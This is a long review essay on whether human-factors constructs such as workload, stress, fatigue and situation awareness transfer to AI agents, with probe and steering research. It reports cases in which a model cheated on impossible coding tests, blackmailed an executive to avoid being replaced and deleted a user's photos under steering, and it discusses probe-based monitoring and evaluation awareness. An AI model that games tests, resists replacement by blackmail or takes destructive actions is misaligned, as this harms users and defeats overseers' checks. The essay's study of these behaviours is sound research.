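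A deadline can cause people stress, but they can also use it to judge when to compromise. That information alone is enough to explain the agents' results, without any stress. Agents that saw the remaining time made nearly the same offers but were much more likely to accept one. A reminder to act with urgency, without any clock, worked even better than the countdown. The word "urgency" may have put the agents in a hurried state, but the reminder is also an instruction to close the deal.

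In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues added two controls. Repeating the total time at every turn helped two models a little and did not help a third, so the countdown does more than remind agents that a deadline exists. Telling agents to estimate the remaining time themselves had mixed effects.

| Model | Total time given once | Agent estimates remaining time | Agent sees remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
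| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

A single state of time pressure doesn't explain this pattern well, since the same instruction helped two models and did nothing for the third. To test whether the urgency mattered, a researcher could replace the urgent reminder with a calm rule to accept any offer better than walking away. If the deal rate rose as much, urgency wouldn't be needed to explain the rise. The researcher could also give the agents a short proofreading task after the negotiation, with no time limit. People who have been rushing may stay careless for a while, but an agent that only changed its bargaining strategy should proofread as well as before.

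Deadlines can also limit the time available for reasoning. A small Qwen model reached a deal in 31 percent of negotiations when it answered directly, but in none when it reasoned at length before each reply, because the reasoning used up the time. *Late but Valuable* (2026), reviewing other work on deadlines, mentions reasoning models that stopped early under time pressure and answered incorrectly. A person who panics may also stop thinking too soon, but a model can be tested directly by limiting it to the same amount of reasoning without mentioning a deadline. If the errors remain, the shorter reasoning is the cause.

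Researchers also call obstacles "pressure". In the travel-planning tests in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents broke more of the user's requirements when the task was longer and the tools were unreliable. Both changes make planning harder, so agents could do worse without being in any special state. To test whether anything carries over, researchers could give some agents unreliable tools in one job, let them finish it, and then give every agent the same new trip to plan.

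### Control over the work

Control over one's work is one of the resources in the job demands-resources model. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which they varied a small language model's control without describing the change to it. Two identical copies of the language model carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions of only one copy. In all 16 pairs tested, the copy with control later learned a new task faster. If control made no difference, a result this one-sided would happen about once in 65,000 experiments.

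No text in the experiment described helplessness or a bad job, so the model had no obvious story to continue. But rewards that depend on actions may also prepare a model's weights for later training in a way that has little to do with helplessness, and the researchers didn't run a told copy. They also changed the weights, which stay fixed in most working agents. A researcher could test an agent in the middle of a job by letting one copy choose the order of its subtasks and making another copy follow the same order. Both would do the same work, and the researcher could then compare how often they skipped a required check on a new task that gave neither of them a choice.

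## Looking for the state inside the model

Experiments on working conditions can show that six rejections change what an agent does next, but not how they change it. The functional reading is that they do so by producing an internal condition. Defenders of this reading should be able to find some trace of that condition in the calculations that turn the text into the agent's next action.

Researchers also use heart monitors and other sensors to study workload in people, but Matthews and colleagues found that bodily measures often disagree with ratings and with one another. One reason is that workload affects heart rate only indirectly, and heart rate also depends on things like caffeine and posture. Changing heart rate doesn't help researchers study workload either, because a drug that slows a pilot's heart doesn't make the landing easier. In a language model, researchers can read every intermediate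 number, change some of them and run the same text again. Internal evidence can therefore be much stronger for agents than for people, but researchers still have to show what a particular pattern of numbers represents.

### Activations, probes and steering

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The model does this in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every word fragment. A probe is a formula that turns such a list into a score for some concept. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs.

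Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used these methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who felt the emotion, without using the word itself. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that were also prominent in neutral text. What remained for "desperate" was a direction, v. For a list of activations a, the two main operations are

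score = a · v ÷ |v|

steered activations = a + c × v ÷ |v|

where c is the strength of the push. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 3) in the desperate stories and (1, −1) over all emotions. Then v is (3, 4), with a length of 5. A new text with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. Steering with a strength of 1 changes the activations to (2.6, 1.8) and the score to 3.

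A probe may have learned features of the stories it was built from instead of the state itself, so it has to be tested on different material. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, and only the dose differed between versions. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" score rose in the later layers. The message contained no frightening words, so the probe was evidently responding to what the dose meant.

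Researchers can then use steering to test whether the pattern affects behavior or merely accompanies it, which they can't do with a heart monitor. The 171 words include "stressed", "overwhelmed", "tired" and "worn out", so researchers could study work states in the same way. However, the most detailed results on behavior are for "desperate" and "calm".

### Failed tests and shrinking budgets

Some of these results concern work under pressure. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. Its "desperate" score started low and rose as its attempts failed. It was high when the model considered exploiting a regularity in the test lists, and fell after this shortcut passed the tests. In another session, the score rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. A "panicked" pattern also appeared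 when an interface got stuck.

These are individual transcripts, and the researchers found many of their examples by searching for high scores. The steering experiments are better evidence. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they strongly increased it. The table shows the effect of weaker steering, equal to 5 percent of the activations' average size, on the adding task and on a test in which an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model.

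| Behavior | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the adding task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |

When researchers increased "desperate" on the adding task, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. So a probe might predict trouble that error counts and self-reports don't, though a developer would have to compare all three on new jobs to find out.

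Increasing either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while decreasing "nervous" increased it, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether a mood is good or bad. Anger increased blackmail up to a point and then reduced it, but this is poor support for an inverted U, because at the highest levels the model told the whole company about the executive's affair. That gave away its leverage but was little better than blackmail.

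The "desperate" score was higher when tests failed, and artificially raising it led to cheating, but the natural rise after failures may not be what makes the model cheat. Jhaveri and colleagues had a similar problem with their internal readings of Gemma. Suppressing "desperate" doesn't settle whether the natural rise causes cheating, because it can push the score below its normal level, and an unusually calm model might cheat less whatever had happened before.

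A better test would subtract only the increase in the pattern that the failures caused, and leave the failures in the text. If the model then cheated no more often than a copy that had not failed, the pattern would explain the effect of failure. If it still cheated more often, the more likely explanation would be that failure had given it a good reason to try something else.

### Whose state the pattern represents

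The probes come from stories about invented characters, so a high score may only mean that the model is processing text about a desperate person. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" score rose dramatically when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. A scheduler that treated this score as a measure of the agent's own state would be mistaking the executive's desperation for the agent's.

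Where researchers read the probe therefore matters. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a nervous user and a calm assistant. Scores at the end of the user's message and at the start of the reply correlated at only 0.11. Scores at the start of the reply also predicted the emotion in the rest of the reply better than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59). A reading at the start of the reply therefore at least relates to what the agent is about to write.

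That still doesn't make it a measure of the agent's own state. The model used nearly unrelated patterns for the current speaker and the other person in the conversation, and it used much the same two patterns when both speakers were invented. The pattern seems to mean "the current speaker is desperate", whoever is speaking. The persona explanation predicts this, but a pattern that changes what the agent does is also the kind of internal condition that the functional reading requires.

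It is also unclear whether the condition lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or was talking about something else. It was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore found no good evidence of an emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. They suggest that the model may instead look up the relevant emotion in the earlier text when needed.

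An agent's state doesn't have to stay active in that way, since a context window full of failures could bring back the same pattern at every step. But a scheduler's decision depends on whether the pattern returns when the next task is unrelated to the failures. To test this, a researcher could give one copy of an agent a history of its own failed calls, a second copy the same calls labeled as a colleague's, and a third copy successful calls and a desperate user. All three would then start the same unrelated task. If the pattern is a condition of the agent, it should be stronger at the start of the first copy's reply than at the start of the others', and removing the excess should make the first copy skip fewer checks. If the pattern is just as strong in the other two copies, the probe is probably detecting a topic.

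Researchers are already having this argument about pain. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a pattern in open models that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements agree with this in some early and middle layers but contradict it in the late ones. Critics of the original work think the pattern only indicates the topic.

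Even a pattern that passed every test could be mislabeled. Ferrara steered a model with the "pain" pattern and had it complete the words "I feel:". With steering at about the original strength, 9 of 10 completions included words like "guilty" and "worthless". None of the 160 completions, across all patterns and strengths, included words for physical pain. Likewise, a pattern that researchers extract from stories about exhausted workers might represent complaining rather than exhaustion.

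### Whether a model can report its own state

Internal measurements also let researchers check a self-report against the state it is supposed to describe, which questionnaire studies could not do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before putting it into words. A model that says "I am thinking about love" only because someone has made the word "love" more likely doesn't meet this last condition.

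Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a "thought", then added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both now old, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. They often did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth condition.

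Both training and what a model has just read can greatly change such reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B before post-training reported an injection in about 40 percent of cases, whether or not there had been one. After post-training it gave no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8 percent of injections at a modest strength. Removing the pattern behind the model's refusals raised detection to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent after it read a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible. An agent's report that nothing is wrong is therefore weak evidence.

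Ferrara's results show how wide the gap can be between a model's internal state and what it reports. Under the pain pattern, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights chose to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 percent under a sadness pattern. But when asked afterwards what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question hardly helped. The model still held the information, because a probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the report began. After extra training, two smaller models learned to report the state without error on new tasks, but this ability carried over poorly to states they had not been trained on.

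Injected patterns are artificial, and a state that arises in ordinary work might be easier to report. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* with eight open models. They used probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity across 100 ten-turn conversations, and asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9. The probe reading before the question explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings, even counting only the cases with a clear positive relationship. The reading after the question explained 13.6 percent. Asking for a rating typically moved the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

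This weakens the case for copying an agent and questioning only one copy. The question can't affect the original's later behavior, but the copy's answer still comes from a state that the question has changed. The ratings also weren't specific, since a rating followed its own probe more closely than any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Larger models did no better, but the largest had 27 billion weights, so today's leading models might still give better reports. A developer who can read the activations has little reason to ask anyway, because a probe adds no text to the context window.

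### Reasoning length and human response times

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can compare its length with the time people take. This gives measures of effort a human counterpart to check them against, which emotion probes don't obviously have. Andrea de Varda and colleagues made this comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

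Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found strong agreement. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of task and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The second figure is based on only seven points, however, and a large gap between arithmetic and visual puzzles accounts for much of it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, also found agreement when 120 people chose the better explanation of short stories. After allowing for the length of the text, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

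The number of reasoning tokens a model uses doesn't always track how hard people find a task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, asked which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, and which of two real words was closer to an invented one. Token counts had no consistent relationship to how hard people found the choice. Models split words into fragments that often don't match the parts people respond to, so the same item may be hard for models and people for different reasons.

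None of these correlations establishes a shared measure of effort. Harder problems take people longer and require more steps from a model, so difficulty alone could explain the correlations. The NASA-TLX has separate scales for mental demand and effort because people can try more or less hard at the same task. Reasoning length could indicate effort only if it varied in a similar way when difficulty stayed the same.

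Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation*, made nearly this comparison with visual puzzles. Models wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But when people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed ones, probably in part because some people gave up early. Among models, failed attempts were longer than successful ones. A second set of problems showed a similar contrast, and a third was less clear. One weakness is that each model tried each puzzle only once, so the results compare different models rather than one model's successful and failed attempts. Still, people and models seem to find the same puzzles hard but respond differently to the difficulty.

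Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which seems to be a direct way to change effort without changing the task. Hu and Wang compared the low, medium and high settings of two open models and found that how much the models wrote matched human times almost equally well at each. They conclude that the models learned during training how much to write for each kind of problem. That is plausible, but on arithmetic the setting barely changed how much they wrote, so the experiment could hardly have shown an effect there.

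Long reasoning can also include work the model doesn't need. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging a small model from writing words like "wait" and "hmm" saved about 1,000 tokens per answer with little loss of accuracy. On present evidence, reasoning length is a fairly good indicator of how difficult a task is for a model but a poor indicator of how hard the model is trying.

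Output length could still help detect a change in one agent. A researcher could give the same short task many times to a copy of the agent from step 1 and a copy from step 200. The task is identical, so any difference in average length must come from the history in the context window. The difference might reflect confusion over contradictory instructions more than effort, but it would be a real change that a scheduler could use.

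### When the weights are closed

Most companies that run agents rent a model from a developer who doesn't let them see or change its activations, so only the developer can use probes or steering. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring patterns such as "desperate" while a model is in use, and sending its work for extra checks when the score is extreme. A developer could pass such readings on to customers, but they would be no more useful than an uncheckable score like "workload 38" unless customers also knew how well the readings predict failures on jobs like theirs.

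Researchers could also study an open model and assume that the closed one is similar. This can help them decide what to test, but it is risky as evidence because models reacted so differently to rejection in Soligo and colleagues' tests. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) warns that even when a single probe transfers between models, a group of related concepts may not keep its structure or its effects on behavior. Levels also shift within one model family. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training raised the scores for "gloomy" and "brooding" and lowered the score for "playful", so an alarm threshold set for one version could be wrong for the next.

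Some evidence doesn't require access to the weights. Providers often report how many reasoning tokens an answer used even if they hide the reasoning, and Chen and colleagues could record it for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Developers can also edit a saved window, for example by deleting the failed calls, and compare what the copies do on an unrelated task.

If deleting the failures from the context window reduces skipped checks, dropped instructions and needlessly long reasoning, it is reasonable to hypothesize that one condition causes all three, though they could still have separate causes. The developer can then justifiably say that a history of failures makes this agent less careful on its next task, and can clear the context window before assigning it.

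## Criteria for accepting, adapting or rejecting a construct

A developer who has shown that failed calls make an agent careless on its next task can report that without using a term from psychology. Borrowing a term such as "overloaded" adds a claim, and in most cases seven tests are enough to decide whether the evidence supports it. It makes sense to start with the tests that don't require an experiment, because a construct that fails one of them doesn't need one.

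| Test | For a label | For a functional state | Result that should end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has stated the claim and what would refute it | Necessary | Necessary | Nobody can name a result that would count against it |
| The construct is sound in people | Irrelevant | Helps | None, but the human name loses its justification |
| Agents have a counterpart to the human mechanism | Irrelevant | Necessary | What causes the state in people can't affect an agent |
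| Scores are stable | Necessary | Necessary | Rewording or rerunning moves the score as much as working conditions do |
| The state is separate from its rivals | Irrelevant | Necessary | A rival such as task difficulty explains all the same results |
| Behavior responds to intervention | Helps | Necessary | Removing the supposed cause changes nothing |
| The score predicts better than simple baselines | Necessary if anyone acts on the score | Helps | Error counts and task length do as well on new jobs (this ends the use of the score, not the claim about the state) |

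To check whether a human mechanism has a counterpart in an agent, it is enough to list what causes the state in people, what it does and what ends it, and then look for each part in the agent. The counterpart doesn't have to resemble a brain. People who face too many demands at once become overloaded, drop some of them and recover when the demands stop. An agent can also receive too many instructions, drop some and do better once a developer removes the excess, so all three parts have a plausible counterpart. People who work for hours get tired, slow down and recover with sleep. An agent may also get worse over a long job, but the hours themselves don't cause the decline and a night's rest doesn't reverse it.

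Stability is hard to test for a human state, because the state itself may have changed between measurements. In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers, Gary Reid describes someone who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday and rated the workload much higher on Monday, after being ill all weekend. The illness may have biased the rating, or the task may really have been more work for a sick person, and nobody can repeat the Monday session to find out. A developer can rerun an agent from the same saved context window, so any spread in the scores is noise.

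Testing a construct takes more than repeating one prompt. Lin also recommends rewording the questions, changing the sampling settings and testing new versions of the model. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and Lin cites large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. So any verdict on a construct applies only to the version tested and has to be checked again after an update.

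One experiment can often test both intervention and separation from rivals. For example, a developer can delete the failed calls and then give the agent an unrelated task.

Measurement invariance isn't among the seven tests because most uses of a score don't need it. It is necessary when someone compares agents with people, for example by saying that an agent is more overloaded than the average pilot.

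A claim that an agent feels strained would need everything in the functional column and a well-supported theory of consciousness that applies to such programs. Scores, logs and internal readings can support the claim but are not enough without such a theory, so a developer who lacks one should stop trying to establish the claim, without concluding that the agent feels nothing.

### Keep, rebuild, rename or drop

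Once a construct has got past the desk, two results mostly decide what to do with it.

| | The score tracks or predicts what it should on new jobs | The score doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the supposed cause changes behavior as the construct predicts | Keep the construct | Rebuild its instrument |
| Changing the supposed cause doesn't | Rename the quantity plainly | Drop the construct |

Rebuilding a measure is worth trying when an agent shows the relevant behavior but the questionnaire doesn't detect it. Lin cites a study in which Ma and colleagues adapted a word-association test to measure a model's attitudes toward neutral words. The results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote, far better than direct questions usually do. Lin also suggests replacing abstract self-descriptions with choices in concrete scenarios. To measure overload, a researcher might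 give the agent twelve instructions and record which ones it follows.

Renaming is appropriate when a score is useful for reasons other than the one its name implies. Lin's default is to name the measured behavior, for example "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness". A researcher who can argue that part of the human theory still applies may write "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns", but must demonstrate measurement equivalence with people to use the human word on its own.

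That last condition seems right for "burnout" but too strict for "load", which is an ordinary engineering term. Adapting a construct probably offers little protection, since most readers will soon shorten "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" to "conscientiousness".

### What a wrong name costs

False reassurance is probably the most harmful mistake. A supervisor who sees a reading of "calm-satisfied" has a reason to check less, but a model can cheat on a task without any sign of desperation in its text. Sühr and colleagues similarly argue that testing language models on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. They don't show that exam results influenced these lawyers, but a good score could easily lead people to assume that a model is as careful with sources as a lawyer should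 be.

Using a human term for a software state can also shift blame. Sühr and colleagues fear that companies will escape liability by humanizing their systems. They point to the chatbot company Character.ai, which argued in a lawsuit over a teenager's death that its chatbot's output was protected speech. Writing "the agent was overwhelmed" in an incident report has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it leaves out who decided how long the job would be.

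Misplaced sympathy usually does less harm. A manager who rests a "tired" agent overnight loses a night's work, and one who resets it to give it a fresh start also loses whatever it had learned about the job.

The cost of misrouted work is easier to calculate. Suppose a failed task costs five hours to repair, and a fresh agent needs one hour to read its way into somebody else's project. Taking the task away from an agent with a bad score pays only if

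(p₁ − p₀) × 5 > 1

where p₁ is that agent's chance of failing and p₀ is the fresh agent's. If the fresh agent fails 10 percent of the time, the other one has to fail more than 30 percent of the time. If the word "overwhelmed" persuades a developer to move the work when the real figure is 15 percent, each move wastes 45 minutes on average.

Rejecting a useful score also wastes time. If agents with a bad score fail 50 percent of the time, ignoring the warning loses an average of (0.5 − 0.1) × 5 − 1 = 1 hour per task. But the scheduler uses only the number, so giving the score a plain name keeps all of this benefit.

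A plain name loses the hypotheses that come with a human one. Someone who calls a decline "fatigue" will think of testing whether rest helps, while someone who calls it "overload" will think of removing instructions. Human names are therefore more useful to researchers choosing an experiment than to supervisors reading a dashboard. If agents turned out to have feelings, a plain name could also make people overlook them, but none of these scores is evidence of a feeling, so the name wouldn't hide anything the scores had detected.

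### Situation awareness in people

Situation awareness has better prospects than most borrowed constructs, because researchers can check whether answers are correct. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley developed the standard account, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending "their meaning" and projecting "their status in the near future" (quoted in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, 2025). For example, a pilot perceives that the fuel gauge reads 900 kilograms, comprehends that this isn't enough for the planned route, and projects that the plane will have to divert within twenty minutes.

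Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first work out everything a person needs to know to do the job, and write questions about all of it. They then freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask a random selection of the questions. The timing and the selection are random because people who can predict them will prepare for them, and may neglect something else to do so. The score is the share of answers that match what was true in the simulation. In her chapter of the 1995 volume, Endsley recommends waiting at least three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that people can build a picture of the situation.

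Pausing a task may change how people do it. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In some, the pilots expected a pause and got one, in others they expected one that never came, and in the rest they knew there would be none. Neither kills nor losses differed clearly between these conditions, although a test with six pilots could miss a moderate effect. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) still lists intrusion as a drawback, along with the difficulty of building pauses into real-world exercises.

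*Measuring Situation Awareness*, which combines 14 systematic reviews, reports stronger evidence for SAGAT than for any other method. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. All of this evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, though they cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. There is less evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Low agreement between items may matter less here, since somebody can know the altitude without knowing the fuel level.

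People can also rate their own awareness, but that works much worse. The most popular rating scale, SART, has ten items, each marked from 1 to 7, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, give the formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation requires, and supply is how much the person has available. Suppose an operator on a quiet night rates understanding at 9 out of 21, demand at 6 and supply at 24. The SART score is 9 − (6 − 24) = 27. A busy colleague who rates understanding at 18, demand at 15 and supply at 20 scores 23, which is lower even though the colleague claims to understand twice as much. People also can't report what they don't know they have missed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SART scores generally don't correlate with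 SAGAT scores, and that self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead.

### Pausing an agent

A developer can pause an agent far more cleanly than Endsley could pause a pilot. The developer saves the window and a snapshot of the files at a random step and puts the questions to a copy, while the original carries on without ever receiving them. Suppose the agent is updating a company's billing program. The copy might get one question for each of Endsley's levels:

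- Perception: Which tests failed in the last run?
- Comprehension: Is the change made at step 140 still in effect?
- Projection: If the invoice test ran now, would it pass?

The log contains the answer about the failed tests and shows whether a later step undid the change. The developer checks the prediction by running the invoice test on the snapshot. This is an advantage over research on people, where nobody can replay a real flight to see what would have happened.

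The comparison is between an agent early in a job and the same agent later, so it doesn't require human norms. But questions about step 200 may be harder than questions about step 20, since more has happened by then. A fresh copy of the model can serve as a control if it receives a short, accurate summary of the facts at step 200.

| Correct answers | Agent at step 20 | Agent at step 200 | Fresh copy with a summary of step 200 |
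|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Comprehension | 88% | 61% | 85% |
| Projection | 74% | 52% | 72% |

The fresh copy does nearly as well as the agent did at step 20, so harder questions explain little of the decline. At step 200 the agent can still find the latest test results, but something about its long history stops it from working out what they mean. The remedy would be a clean summary rather than a rest. If the fresh copy had also scored 61 percent on comprehension, the decline would not be evidence that the agent's condition had changed.

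Scoring answers against an answer key reduces two problems with questionnaires. An agent biased towards "yes" will make errors when the correct answer is "no", so response bias can be detected if the questions include enough of both kinds. A persona is also a much less plausible explanation for correct answers, because playing a well-informed engineer won't tell a model which tests failed.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, did something close to this with agents in text-based household tasks. They added a yes-or-no question to an agent's history, such as whether a key was in a box, and measured how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no". They then subtracted its preference on the same question without the history. If the preference for "yes" is 1.2 with the history and 2.0 without it, the result is −0.8, so the history pushed the model toward "no". If the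 key is in the box, this counts as a wrong belief even though the model would still answer "yes".

Wang and colleagues examined 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something it had just observed. Before acting, the agents favored neither the correct result nor the wrong one. After acting, they strongly expected the wrong result, and the observation that contradicted this expectation hardly changed it. Because the researchers selected only cases of ignored observations, the results don't show how often agents ignore them. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the agents' answers became correct, and the agents succeeded much more often. This shows that these agents could do the tasks with the right information. It is weaker evidence that a wrong belief had caused the failures, because the description also makes the task easier.

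### What correct answers leave open

SAGAT blanks the displays so that pilots have to answer from memory. This procedure has no exact equivalent for agents. The developer can block an agent's tools while it answers, but its context window still holds a word-for-word record of what the tools returned, and emptying the window would also erase the agent's memory. A correct answer therefore shows that the agent can find a fact when asked, but not that it was using the fact before the question.

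*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 134 unfamiliar household games. The best agent solved 91.8 percent of them, and still solved 74.6 percent when every observation was blank. This was partly because the list of permitted actions showed where things were, since an agent can only "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" if the bowl is there. A simple script that searched places in a fixed order, checking only for the object it needed, solved all 134. Success in these games is therefore poor evidence of awareness.

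Chen and Chen also test whether an agent uses a fact. They change one detail in the text so that a different action becomes correct, then measure how far the agent's choice of action follows. A result of 1 means that it follows completely and 0 means that it ignores the change. The best agent scored 0.50 for changes to its observations, but only 0.03 when they changed a report of a successful action to "Nothing happens". The agents were small models that had rarely if ever encountered such failures in training, so stronger agents may do much better. This test complements asking the agent, which shows whether the information is available to it but not whether the information affects what it does.

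A wrong answer isn't always the agent's fault either. Richard Pew, another contributor to the 1995 volume, distinguished ideal situation awareness from what a person could attain with the information available. If another program deletes a file at step 150 and the agent last looked at step 90, its belief that the file exists is out of date, but nothing in its context window contradicts it. The developer should score answers against both the real state of the files and the information the agent had received. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) reports that agents ended with a more accurate picture when they stopped to check their surroundings during a long task, although each check took the place of an action.

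The score would still be worth using in a scheduler only if the share of wrong answers predicted an agent's failures on new jobs better than recent errors and task length do. Even in people, awareness is only moderately related to performance, according to *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies. Writing good questions also takes expert judgment, and a developer who writes easy ones will get good scores even from an agent with poor awareness.

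The construct's name also needs care, because AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances, as *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) explains. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that they test, among other things, whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated rather than serving real users. An agent could do this very well and still be unable to identify which of the program's tests failed. "Accuracy about the current state of the task" is longer but hard to misunderstand, and it does not suggest that the agent is conscious of the billing program.

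### Levels of automation and human reliability analysis

Some ideas from human factors, such as levels of automation, need much less of this checking because they describe how people have arranged a job. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. It has ten levels. At the lowest, a person does everything. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action and either waits for the person's approval or allows a limited time to object before carrying it out. At the highest, it acts without regard to the person. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating the automation of four kinds of work separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

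A coding agent might be allowed to read any file without asking but need approval to delete one. The developer can verify this by checking the permission settings and having the agent try to delete a file, and the result doesn't depend on any theory about the agent's condition. The human's role is less certain, because someone who approves 200 requests in a row without reading them has in practice given the agent a higher level of automation than the settings specify.

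*KRAIL* (2024) describes human reliability analysis as a way to estimate how likely people are to make errors in complex systems such as nuclear plants. An analyst typically splits a job into steps, estimates the chance of an error at each one, and asks what would catch it. In SPAR-H, a common method, a simple action starts with an error probability of 0.001. The analyst multiplies this by 5 if the written procedure is poor and by 2 if stress is high, so the probability is 0.01 when both apply.

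Splitting a task into steps transfers to agents almost unchanged, and so does the idea that poor instructions raise the error rate. The multipliers don't transfer, and some of them refer to inner states. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) lists cognitive load among the factors that change error probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues include physiological causes. A developer should leave out stress and fitness for duty, and measure how bad instructions affect the agent itself.

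Measuring is also much easier with agents. Xiao and colleagues explain that data on human errors are scarce, because an error with a probability of 0.001 may occur only once in 1,000 observations, so most methods rely on experts' estimates. A developer can run the same step 3,000 times overnight. If there are no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.001, because a step with an error rate of 0.001 would complete 3,000 runs without an error only about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

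Copies of one model are poor at catching each other's errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 percent of cases and a checker misses 5 percent of errors. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all cases contain an error that the checker misses. But a checker built on the same model may miss the very errors that model tends to make. If it misses half of them, the figure is 0.005, ten times as high. Analysts of human reliability already adjust for this kind of dependence when two operators share the same training, so here developers can use the human method to identify a real problem.

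### Verdicts on five constructs

These verdicts apply to functional states in agents whose weights stay fixed while they work. If an agent's weights kept changing as it worked, fatigue and burnout would need to be reconsidered, because effects could then build up from one day to the next.

| Construct | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Rebuild the instrument | Excessive demands have a plausible counterpart in agents, but human rating scales don't measure their effects reliably |
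| Fatigue | Rename, for example as "decline with a long history" | Performance can fall over a job, but the cause is text in the window and rest doesn't help |
| Burnout | Drop | By definition it comes from chronic stress, and nothing in these agents wears down over months |
| Stress | Rename each effect after its cause, such as "effect of repeated rejection" | Rejection, threats and deadlines change different models in different ways, so one state doesn't explain the results |
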